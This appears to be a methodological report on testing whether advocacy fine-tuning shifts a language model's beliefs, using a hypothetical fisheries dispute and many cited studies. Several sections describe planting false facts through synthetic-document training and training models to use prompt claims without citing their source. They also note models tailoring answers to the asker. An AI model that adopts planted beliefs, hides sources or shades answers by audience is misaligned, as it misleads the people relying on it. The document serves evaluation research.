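Every model answers all the questions in neutral mode, with an instruction such as "Give your own best assessment, not anyone's official position." Reworded and indirect questions come later, to test whether a change holds up. The basic comparison must use the same wording for every model, and three forms of answer are useful for it.

The most sensitive is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. If the prompt ends with a yes-or-no question, the tester can read the probabilities of the next token and calculate

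p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

adding together different spellings of each word. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, used the same calculation with "true" and "false" to study fact-checking by language models. They also checked the sum in the denominator, which they call the answer mass. One of their models put no more than 3% of its probability on the answer words after training, so p would have been a ratio of two tiny numbers and might have meant nothing. Five of the 11 combinations of model family and size that they tried failed this check or a similar one.

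A simpler method is a forced choice, in which the model must reply with one word and the tester counts the replies. This works with any model, including commercial ones that don't reveal probabilities, but it can miss small changes. When AlDahoul and Zaki told commercial models that the person posting a claim had already made two false posts, the one-word verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. However, the same models' ratings of how likely the claim was to be false, on a scale from 0 to 100, did change.

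This test is a positive control, which checks that the instrument responds to something that should affect it. The ministry could insert a sentence reporting that both states blamed the trawlers in a joint survey, then confirm that the answers change. If they don't, the instrument may also be missing drift elsewhere, so finding none would not be reassuring.

Free-text answers are closest to what the minister will read. A separate judge model can score each reply for how strongly it supports the claim, how one-sided it is, and whether it avoids answering. The judge's input should not identify which model wrote the reply, and people should check a sample of the scores. Another useful check is to give the judge two batches of answers from the original model, because any systematic difference it finds between them is an error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language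 Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, using two samples from the same model.

The three forms won't always agree. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes described Vladimir Putin in words that matched a score of 2.5 on a seven-point scale and then gave him 3.5. The tester should therefore choose one form as the main measure in advance and report the others beside it.

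### Why every conversation must be fresh

Asking the ministry's model for a speech and then, in the same conversation, for its honest view would be a bad test of training, as the rest of that experiment shows. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. They then said the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin, telling it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions".

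The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. On a standardised scale, they averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, about zero after the one on statistics, and −1.03 after a hostile one. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports a gap between freely chosen favourable and hostile essays of 1.5 points for Putin's leadership and two points for his impact on Russia. The model's weights did not change between the essay and the rating.

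Researchers disagree about how to interpret this result. In a second study of 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely but hinted at which essay would be more useful. The apparent choice made the shift larger, from 0.85 to 1.24 for favourable essays and from −0.91 to −1.08 for hostile ones. People show a similar pattern in cognitive dissonance experiments, adjusting their attitudes to fit what they have freely done. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but they did not claim that it is conscious.

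Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offered a simpler explanation: anything in the context window (all the text a model processes when it writes) can influence the answer, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations they supplied the essay in the user's message. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in those conversations too, so the model did not need to have written it.

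Lehr and colleagues had considered "context window effects" and thought these might explain part of the result, but not the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), they denied treating the model as human and presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The critics' three experiments did not vary choice, so they do not test that part of the original finding. Still, offering a choice also changes the prompt, and prompts can change answers for many reasons that have nothing to do with a self. The critics' explanation seems safer for now. The ministry can leave the question open, because both sides' data show that an essay can change the ratings that follow it.

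The effect also occurs with topics other than Putin and formats other than essays. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' positions before and after long exchanges. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political issues just from reading long political texts. Factual answers can also change. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept its correct answer to exam-style questions only 27.32% of the time after three turns of misleading persuasion.

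Geng and colleagues write the change as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer, c the accumulated text and ∅ an empty context. Adding the weights θ to their notation separates the two causes:

context effect: p_θ(y | x, ∅) → p_θ(y | x, c)

training effect: p_original(y | x, ∅) → p_trained(y | x, ∅).

To measure the effect of training, the tester must start a new conversation for every question and turn off memory, web search and file access. If the models run on a company's servers, the tester should also alternate between the original and trained models. Lehr and colleagues noticed in pilot studies that GPT-4o's ratings varied by day and by account, so they ran their three essay conditions in matched groups on the same account and day.

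In real briefings, however, officials will often paste in the ministry's own files, so a separate test is needed in which every model reads the same files before answering. Removing the most partisan sentences from the files may not help much. When Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 sentences most closely related to each political question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, which suggests that the overall slant of the material mattered more than particular facts.

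### Calculating drift

Probabilities are awkward to compare directly. A move from 50% to 55% is a small change of mind, but a move from 1% to 6% makes something six times as likely. Log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), handle this better. The first move is 0.20 in log-odds and the second is 1.84. For a single question,

drift = logit(p after) − logit(p before)

net drift = logit(p advocate) − logit(p placebo)

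directional drift = ½ [logit(p advocate) − logit(p opposite side)].

Here p is the probability of the answer that favours the ministry, so positive drift always means movement towards the ministry's side. Net drift is the advocate's drift minus the placebo's, so the original model's answer cancels out.

Suppose the question is whether the neighbour's trawlers caused most of the fall in the cod stock, and the models give these invented answers:

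| Model | Probability of "yes" | Log-odds | Drift from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | −0.41 | none |
| Placebo | 0.43 | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| Advocate | 0.55 | +0.20 | +0.61 |
| Opposite-side | 0.34 | −0.66 | −0.26 |

The net drift is 0.20 − (−0.28) = 0.48, so the advocate's odds of "yes" are about 1.6 times the placebo's. The directional drift is [0.20 − (−0.66)] / 2 = 0.43.

The placebo model also drifted towards "yes", so measuring from the original model exaggerates the movement of the ministry's advocate and hides some of the movement of the neighbour's opposite-side model. On that measure, the ministry's training appears more than twice as powerful as the neighbour's (0.61 against 0.26), but the shifts from the placebo are +0.48 and −0.38. Their average, 0.05, is the shift that both kinds of advocacy training share, and it is negligible here. A large shared shift might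 mean that learning to argue had made the model more likely to commit to an answer.

The minister should also see how far the model has drifted from the original. If routine training on harbour notices makes the model more confident about the trawlers, the ministry's arguments did not cause this, but the minister's briefing has still changed.

Log-odds exaggerate small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is 2.3 in log-odds, several times the drift in the example, although the change is too small to matter in practice. A simple remedy is to treat anything below 0.01 as 0.01 and anything above 0.99 as 0.99. The tester then averages drift separately for each kind of question, since a large shift on fishing claims could be hidden if averaged with answers to several hundred questions about capital cities.

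### Flip rates

A flip rate is the share of questions on which two models choose different answers. It's easier than log-odds to explain to non-specialists, but much cruder. On a two-option question, a change in an answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, while a change from 0.05 to 0.45 does not.

The direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. If the advocate and the placebo disagree on 24 of 200 questions, with the advocate closer to the ministry on 18 and closer to the neighbour on six, the flip rate is 12% but the net flip rate towards the ministry is only 6%. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This calculation is an exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the models disagree.

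### A comparison on fact-checking models

AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, changes which posters' claims a model rates as true. They took claims that PolitiFact had already rated and attributed them to invented posters, so that the same claim might come from a line cook or an accountant. The job gap is the model's extra tendency to call a claim false when the poster has the lower-status job. They measured it in probit units, a scale similar to log-odds on which 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points for a claim the model is equally likely to call true or false.

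The study compared six families of models before and after post-training. The gap rose by 0.021 in Tülu-3 70B and by 0.023 in OLMo-2 32B, less than one percentage point in each case. Both models were trained with versions of Tülu-3, an openly published recipe. The gap did not reliably rise under Meta's, Alibaba's or Mistral's recipes, and Google's model failed a positive control. The most informative comparison is between Tülu-3 70B and Meta's own chat model, because both start from the same Llama weights. The gap changed by −0.002 in Meta's version, so the cause must be the recipe rather than the original model. The ministry's placebo and opposite-side models allow the same kind of inference, with fewer differences between the copies.

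Tülu-3's gap also grew in steps. It was up by 0.012 after the model had imitated example conversations, by 0.016 after training on preferences between answers, and by 0.021 at the end. AlDahoul and Zaki could read the poster's job from OLMo-2's activations almost perfectly at every stage, but the model came to use that information differently. A lower-status job pushed the original model slightly towards "true" and the trained model slightly towards "false".

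An effect this small needs careful controls. The invented profiles also gave details such as star signs, pets and favourite colours, which have no bearing on whether a claim is true. Training changed one model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by as much as 0.029, more than it changed the reaction to jobs in Tülu-3. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore estimated how far reactions to irrelevant details typically drift:

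σ²_drift = average squared change − average squared standard error,

or zero if that is negative. They counted a change in the job gap only if it was still above zero after they subtracted 1.96 × √(SE² + σ²_drift), where SE is its own standard error. The ministry can do the same with groups of control questions. If the average answer about herring biology or school uniforms moves by 0.3, a movement of 0.3 on the trawlers is unremarkable.

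They also warn against scaling up the original model's gap before subtracting it. They did this at first because post-training had made the models better at separating true claims from false ones. In one smaller model, the correction turned a change of 0.011, which was close to zero, into an apparent effect of 0.069. Reports should give the unadjusted change first, with adjusted versions as a check.

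The flip rates show a smaller effect than the probabilities. In OLMo-2, about 2% of paired verdicts differed by job at every stage, so the overall rate alone would have suggested no change. But the net rate went from 0.9 points in favour of lower-status posters to almost zero. AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models and found that none gave more doubtful verdicts on lower-status posters. They could not tell whether training had changed those models, because they had no earlier versions for comparison.

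### How many questions and how many runs

Since every model answers the same questions, the tester should compare the models question by question. Some questions get a high probability from every model and others a low one, and pairing removes this variation. If log-odds have a standard deviation of σ across questions in each model, and the two models' answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the differences is

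σ_d² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

For an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 σ_d² / δ²

questions. With σ = 1.5, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, this comes to about 90. Without pairing, each model would need nearly 900. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a fuller version of the calculation, along with formulas for paired and grouped questions.

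Paraphrases and repeated answers add less information than new questions. If a tester writes 40 questions in 25 wordings each, and drift has a correlation of 0.8 between wordings of the same question, the 1,000 results carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same item.

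The usual remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. This method draws questions at random with replacement, keeps every wording of a question together with every model's answers to it, and recalculates the average drift. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives a confidence interval.

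That interval covers the choice of questions but not the luck of a training run. If runs of the same recipe differ in their average log-odds by a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of net drift is roughly

√[σ_d² / n + τ² (1/k_A + 1/k_P)],

where k_A and k_P are the numbers of advocate and placebo runs. Suppose τ is 0.1. With one run of each, the standard error stays above 0.14 however many questions the tester asks. Four runs of each and only 90 questions bring it down to 0.10. Money spent on a thousand extra questions would often do more good if it paid for another training run.

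Four runs of each is also a sensible minimum for a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "advocate" and "placebo" among the trained models to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Three runs of each allow only 20 label assignments, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, while four of each allow 70, so it can reach 0.03. A nonsignificant result would still not show that drift is absent. An equivalence test is needed to show that drift is smaller than a margin set in advance.

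The opposite-side model is especially useful if the ministry can do only a few runs. Directional drift is half the difference between two models, so its standard error is half that of a full difference, assuming that the runs vary by similar amounts. In the trawler example, with four runs of each model and 90 questions, the standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, while the drift to be detected falls only from 0.48 to 0.43.

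## Checking answers across framings, tasks and challenges

If the net drift of 0.48 on the trawler question exceeds the noise between training runs, it shows only that the ministry's training changed the model's answer to one question in one wording. The model may have learned little more than a sentence, or it may now rely on the claim whenever cod comes up, so that even a minister who never mentions trawlers gets different advice. To find out which, the tester asks about the claim in other ways, sets tasks that depend on it, and argues against it.

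The original, placebo and opposite-side models need the same checks, because models contradict themselves and change their answers under pressure even without advocacy training.

### Seven variations on a question

| Variation | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Was fishing by the neighbour's fleet the main reason the cod declined? | Whether the drift is tied to one wording |
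| Negation | Did the neighbour's trawlers cause half of the fall or less? | Whether the model has become readier to say yes |
| Swapped country names | A record of two fleets' catches, shown again with the names exchanged | Whether the model judges by the record or by the name |
| Another language | The same question in the neighbour's language | Whether the drift is tied to the language of the training text |
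| A different asker | The same question from a minister, a student or an official of the neighbouring state | Whether the model suits its answer to its audience |
| A bet | Would you pay 45 crowns for a ticket worth 100 if an independent survey blames the trawlers? | Whether the model's decisions match its stated probability |
| A task that doesn't name the claim | Draft a ten-year plan for the cod fleet, assuming the neighbour's boats leave | Whether the model uses the claim in its work |

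Some of the paraphrases should avoid the ministry's favourite phrases, because drift that disappears without them is probably a habit of wording. It also helps to keep the question the same and change the text around it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a harmless sentence on the same general topic before each question, then compared 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without. Across 16 models, stable answers were more likely to be correct. On one set of short factual questions, a correct answer had a higher stability score than an incorrect one about 82% of the time. The figure was 77% for stability under paraphrase and 49% for the models' own stated confidence, which is no better than guessing.

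Swapping the countries' names requires a prompt that contains all the facts, because the swap doesn't change what each country actually did at the bank. The tester could write a short record of two fleets' catches, ask which fleet did more damage, then exchange the names and leave the numbers in place. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) used this kind of substitution on disputes between real countries. When GPT-4o-mini answered in French as a Chinese patriot, it sided with China against the UK every time. After the substitution, the split was 47% to 53%, so both the names and the content affected its verdicts.

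Using invented countries avoids a model's memories of real ones, but their names can still carry associations. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest of eight invented countries (+0.88) and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03), while Mistral's model rated Bretherland highest. Testers who invent names should therefore try several pairs and swap the names in each pair too. The study also found that the language of the prompt amplified such biases, so testers should compare the advocate's answers in the neighbour's language with the original model's answers in that language.

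A fact about cod does not depend on who asks. If the advocate tells the minister 55% and an official from the neighbouring state 30%, the training has probably taught it to change its answers to suit its audience, and the minister can't tell which answer to rely on.

For the bet, the tester offers the ticket at prices from 5 to 95 crowns and records the price at which the model stops buying. If the original model's stated probability was 40%, an advocate that states 55% but won't pay more than 40 crowns is deciding much as the original would. Some models may be reluctant to gamble, so the tester should also offer a ticket that pays if the survey clears the trawlers.

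### The sure profit from inconsistent answers

The most exact check compares the probabilities a model gives to a claim and to its negation, which must add up to 1. If they don't, someone can bet against the model and profit whether or not the claim is true. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by the size of that guaranteed profit.

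They treat the model's probabilities as prices set by a dealer who adjusts them after each trade. A trader who moves a statement's price from p₀ to p₁ earns ln(p₁ / p₀) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it is false. Suppose the model gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent, and earns

ln(p / a) + ln(p / (1 − b)) if the claim is true

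ln((1 − p) / (1 − a)) + ln((1 − p) / b) if the claim is false.

The guaranteed profit is largest when these two amounts are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the violation

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = b = 0.55, the trader moves both prices to 0.50. One trade loses 0.095 and the other gains 0.105, whichever answer is true, so V is about 0.01, or one cent. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure from roughly this value, a threshold they chose to match probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which also add up to 110%. With a = 0.70 and b = 0.45, the trader moves the prices to 0.63 and 0.37, and V is about 0.024.

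The violation grows roughly with the square of the difference between the pair's sum and 1, and it is larger for probabilities near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, which is as far from 1 as the sum of the pair that sets the threshold, but their violation is larger, at 0.057. A few extreme answers can therefore dominate the average violation, so a report should also give the share of pairs that fail.

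That share can be high without any advocacy training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on more than half of its negation pairs. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested three open models with three to four billion parameters. In simulated exchanges of opinion, Qwen3-4B's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to 1.18 on average, and any pair with that total has a violation of at least 0.033. All three models were also inconsistent on a set of 24 artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes. The discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change from paraphrasing.

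The trader's price p is more useful to the ministry than a count of failures, because it separates movement towards the claim from a greater readiness to say yes. In log-odds,

combined estimate: logit(p) = ½ [logit(a) − logit(b)]

yes-bias = ½ [logit(a) + logit(b)].

Suppose the original model gave 0.40 to the claim about the trawlers and 0.60 to its opposite, and the advocate gives 0.55 to the claim and still 0.60 to its opposite. The direct answer has drifted by 0.61, but the combined estimate has moved only from 0.40 to 0.47, a drift of 0.30. The other half of the apparent movement towards the ministry comes from yes-bias, which has also risen by 0.30.

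Combining the two estimates does not always improve accuracy. Imel and Qi averaged each answer with the one implied by its opposite, and by the end of their simulations the average beat the better of the two wordings for only one of the three models. Some models also misjudge statements containing the word "not". *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found this in several models trained only to predict text, even though probes could read the truth of the negated statements from the models' activations. Later training corrected the answers. The ministry's training could also change how well the model handles negation, for better or worse, without changing its beliefs about cod, so the negation in the table says "half of the fall or less" instead of using "not".

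The same measure works for other relations between probabilities, such as those between nested events. A recovery within five years can't be more likely than one within ten, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes nested events among its betting-based checks. Conditional probabilities may be the most revealing for the ministry. Let s be the probability that the neighbour's boats leave, r the probability that the stock recovers if they do, and j the probability of both. A consistent model has j = s × r, and Paleka and colleagues derive the violation as

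V = −2 ln(√(srj) + √((1 − sr)(1 − j))).

If the original model gave s = 0.4, r = 0.5 and j = 0.2, its violation was zero. If advocacy training raises r to 0.8 and leaves the other two unchanged, the violation becomes 0.019. The model has learned to predict a recovery when asked the question that sounds like one from a press conference, but its joint forecast hasn't changed to match.

### Consistency, accuracy and conversion

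Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate. They built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used questions from prediction markets and news articles to ask them about events after their training data ended. The table shows the correlation between each forecaster's consistency violations and its Brier score (lower is better). A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

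| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy fairly well overall, and consistency on conditional probabilities predicted it best, but on news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more on negations were slightly more accurate. The relation is probably due in part to better models doing better at everything. Error rates on a general exam-style test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the combined consistency checks. When the researchers used the trader's prices to correct GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent on the corrected checks but not reliably more accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question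 also passes several of the checks, although its answers give no information about what will happen.

Consistency scores also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts about stock returns, and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. The text surrounding each question should therefore be the same for every model.

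None of these checks can show that advocacy training left a model's belief unchanged, because a fully converted model can be as consistent as one that never changed its answers. If the original gave 0.30 to the ministry's claim and 0.70 to its opposite, and the advocate gives 0.80 and 0.20, both have a violation of zero because each pair sums to 1. Consistency is informative only alongside the direction of the answers. If the direct answer has moved and now contradicts related answers, the change may be shallow. If the related answers have moved with it, the result is more worrying, because the training has either changed the belief or taught the model a very thorough script.

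### How deeply a planted claim takes hold

Slocum and colleagues built their tests of belief depth to tell a changed belief from a learned phrase. They used 24 false facts, ranging from very plausible to absurd, and usually planted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others were false versions of events the model could have read about, subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), or direct contradictions of basic knowledge (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

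The tests carry over to the ministry's case without much change.

| Test | In the original study | For the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write the code for a smart oven, after planting a false baking temperature | Write a program that sets yearly cod quotas |
| Causal implication | Ask about heat safety in commercial bakeries | Ask what surveys should find in waters closed to the neighbour's boats |
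| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of guesses) | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Estimate how many tonnes of cod the bank would hold if only one fleet had fished it |
| Self-critique | Find what is false in a text that supports the planted fact | Find the errors in a briefing that blames the trawlers |
| First principles | Tell the model it was trained on something false and should answer from common sense | The same, on fishery and control questions |
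| Debate | Have a second model argue against the fact for four turns | Have a second model argue for warmer water |

Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, direct editing and training on synthetic documents as ways of planting a fact. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the particular weights thought to store an association.

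Direct editing performed poorly on every check, often planting one consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompting and document training both made the model use the planted fact in tasks, implications and estimates, though much less when the fact was absurd. Prompted models often abandoned the fact when told to reason from first principles or when a second model argued with them. Document-trained models mostly kept it under the same challenges, and some tried to persuade the second model. They also failed to spot the falsehood in a supporting text unless the falsehood was one of the least plausible. Truth probes gave a broadly similar ranking of the facts by plausibility.

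In a separate control, the researchers told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It pretended well on open questions and multiple choice, but badly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. If the ministry's model is only pretending, it should show a similar drop. If it keeps blaming the trawlers in the quota program and in the critique, pretending is a much less likely explanation.

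In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to planted beliefs, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. One example of its reasoning includes the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still ends with the planted 450°F. The minister therefore can't expect to undo the training by asking the model to reason carefully.

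With the amount of training text fixed, more varied documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it use the fact much more in answering indirect ones. A ministry that trains on one press line reworded a thousand times may therefore get a shallower change than one that trains on a varied archive of reports, speeches and letters. The probability the original model gave to a false answer, which the ministry can measure before training, predicted fairly well how firmly the model held that answer after training (r² was near 0.6 for most tests). The original model's own rating of the fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

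The tests have some weaknesses. The researchers used Claude to judge whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and skipped answers that fitted neither clearly. For the ministry, vagueness about warmer water may be part of the problem, so the results should include the share of skipped answers. Training can also make a model bring up a subject more often whether or not it believes the claim, so a quota program that mentions trawlers in a comment is weaker evidence of belief than one whose numbers depend on them. The untrained model already favoured many of the false versions of recent events because they were plausible, so the training explains only part of the trained model's preference for them.

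The first-principles instruction tells the model that its training was false, which encourages it to retract something. If the advocate also retracts true statements about herring when given this instruction, its retraction about the trawlers is weak evidence of what it believes.

### Giving way in an argument

A model that gives way in the debate test may only be agreeing with the person it is talking to, so giving way doesn't show that it never believed the claim. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) provides good evidence for this explanation.

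Six models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. GPT-4o then wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer over up to four turns. After each turn, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for a bare yes or no, and kept this exchange out of the conversation so that it could not influence later turns. This check can reveal when a model politely rejects an argument in its reply but changes its answer, or accepts the argument but keeps its answer. Resistance was the percentage of questions on which the model had not switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

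Average resistance ranged from 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 3.5% for Llama 3.2-3B, which made 82.5% of its changes immediately after the first message. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 resisted better than the 72-billion-parameter version (49.3% against 32.5%), so larger models were not always more resistant. All six models are now old, and current ones may resist longer.

A model that gives way to a persuasive argument may still have believed its original answer firmly, since a single instruction can make it much more resistant. In a later test, GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 95.0% when its system prompt told it to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The instruction contained no medical or general knowledge, so it can't have given the model better grounds for its answers. Training on 400 examples of resisting persuasion raised the figure to 98.6%. Similar training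 raised Llama 3.3-70B's resistance only from 13.1% to 13.7%.

This matters for the ministry because advocacy training may teach this kind of resistance. A model that has learned to rebut journalists will probably keep its answer in a debate whether or not it treats that answer as true. The remedy is to argue with every model about control questions too. Suppose the original kept its answer in 40% of debates about trawlers and 45% of debates about unrelated facts, and the advocate keeps its answer in 75% and 80%. Both rates rose by 35 points, so the advocate has become more resistant in general, and the debates give no reason to think it is especially committed to the ministry's claim. It would also help to run one debate with real evidence about water temperature and another with only insistence, since a good adviser should yield only to the evidence.

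Asking a model how confident it is can change how well it resists persuasion. Huang and colleagues found that asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer lowered average resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, and the affected models changed their answers sooner. They had expected the opposite, because stating an attitude can strengthen resistance in people. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, but Llama 3.2-3B became more resistant, as did Mistral 7B on the factual questions. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually fallen turn by turn beforehand, so the scores are informative. But a tester who asks for them in only some debates will mistake their effect for drift. Using token probabilities, where available, avoids this problem.

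Who does the persuading also matters, but the effect differs between models. A note presenting the persuader as a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3-70B's resistance on general knowledge from 45.3% to 31.6%, but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9% to 27.4%. The ministry therefore can't assume it knows whether its model will defer to a minister.

### False facts in the prompt

A model may use what it reads in a prompt, such as ministry files that officials paste into a briefing request, without treating it as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied this with tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. In one example, they wrote in the prompt that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted a response as belief only if it used the false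 fact and did not name the prompt as its source.

Before training, Qwen3-8B often went along with the false fact in its prompt but almost always said that the fact came from the prompt. Training it on documents about other false facts, each with its fact stated in the prompt, raised the belief rate on simple questions about facts not seen in training from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. On implications and rough estimates, the trained model often came close to models trained separately on each fact. It was weaker when a user twice told it that reliable sources disagreed. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, used the false facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

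The ministry should therefore record both whether a briefing uses a claim and whether it attributes the claim to a source. The words "according to the ministry's own survey" let the minister discount a claim that the trawlers caused most of the fall. If the advocate drops such attributions more often than the placebo does when both read the same files, the minister has lost useful information, even if neither model's answer to the direct question has changed.

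A missing attribution is still poor evidence of belief if the training discouraged attributions. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded their model for using the prompt's facts without mentioning the prompt. Its belief rate rose on most tests, but they warn that it may have learned to stop citing the source without believing the facts any more strongly. The ministry could teach its model to drop attributions by accident, since raters who score speeches for persuasiveness will probably mark down "according to the ministry". The tester should find out what the raters rewarded before relying on any of these tests, and should keep the test questions out of training.

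## Scoring forecasts for accuracy, calibration and one-sidedness

Checks on wording, tasks and arguments can show how firmly a model keeps to the ministry's claim about the trawlers, but not whether the claim is right. Nobody can rerun the past thirty years at the bank without the neighbour's boats, and the ministry is a party to the dispute. Forecasts avoid this problem because later events show whether they were right. Suppose the advocate gives an 80% chance that the neighbour's fleet will exceed its March quota, while the original model gives 50%. In April both states will know what happened. After a few hundred such questions, the tester can tell which model's forecasts were more accurate without ruling on who caused the decline.

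Forecasts can also help us distinguish slant from learning, because an advocate model that has learned something true from the ministry's catch records should predict landings better than the original model.

### Avoiding questions with known answers

The questions must resolve after every model's training data ends. The advocate's data ends on the date of the latest document in the ministry's archive, which may be much later than the original model's cutoff. If the archive mentions that the neighbour exceeded its quota last March, the advocate can repeat this instead of forecasting it, and will seem to have gained skill. The placebo's harbour notices should run to the same date as the archive, because otherwise the advocate may outscore the placebo just because its training data is more recent.

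Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture,

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and w is the share of the answer that the model has absorbed. The squared error then shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast was 0.3 and the event happened. With w = 0.5 the forecast becomes 0.65, and the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.12. Half the leaked information removes three quarters of the error.

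A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did better on the earlier questions, probably because models know more about the months close to their cutoff. An auditor would normally read this pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from memorisation, and recommend adding outside information, such as a comparison model known to be free of leakage.

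Testers can avoid waiting months for events by using past ones, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this can go wrong. A question may reveal its answer by having already been settled. If a tester in 2025 uses only settled questions and asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and 10% in another, were easy to answer for this kind of reason. Search engines with date limits also return pages updated after the limit. Published training cutoffs are unreliable too, so it is safer to use events from after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

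Telling a model to ignore its knowledge of past outcomes does not reliably work. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that models told to "pretend not to know" these outcomes do not behave as if they were ignorant of them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) suggests this is because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from after a given date. Its method instead dates every claim in the model's written reasoning, which may catch some leaks, but only those the model writes down.

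### Matched pairs and identical background

As with the stated answers, half the questions should favour each side, but here each question should be paired with one from the other side whose outcome matches in subject, time span and rough likelihood. One pair might be about whether each state's fleet will land more cod next March than it did this March. A few dozen control questions, perhaps on storms or herring prices, would show whether training has changed the model's forecasting in general. Records of the outcomes should come from a body that both states accept, since the ministry's own statistics may be part of the dispute.

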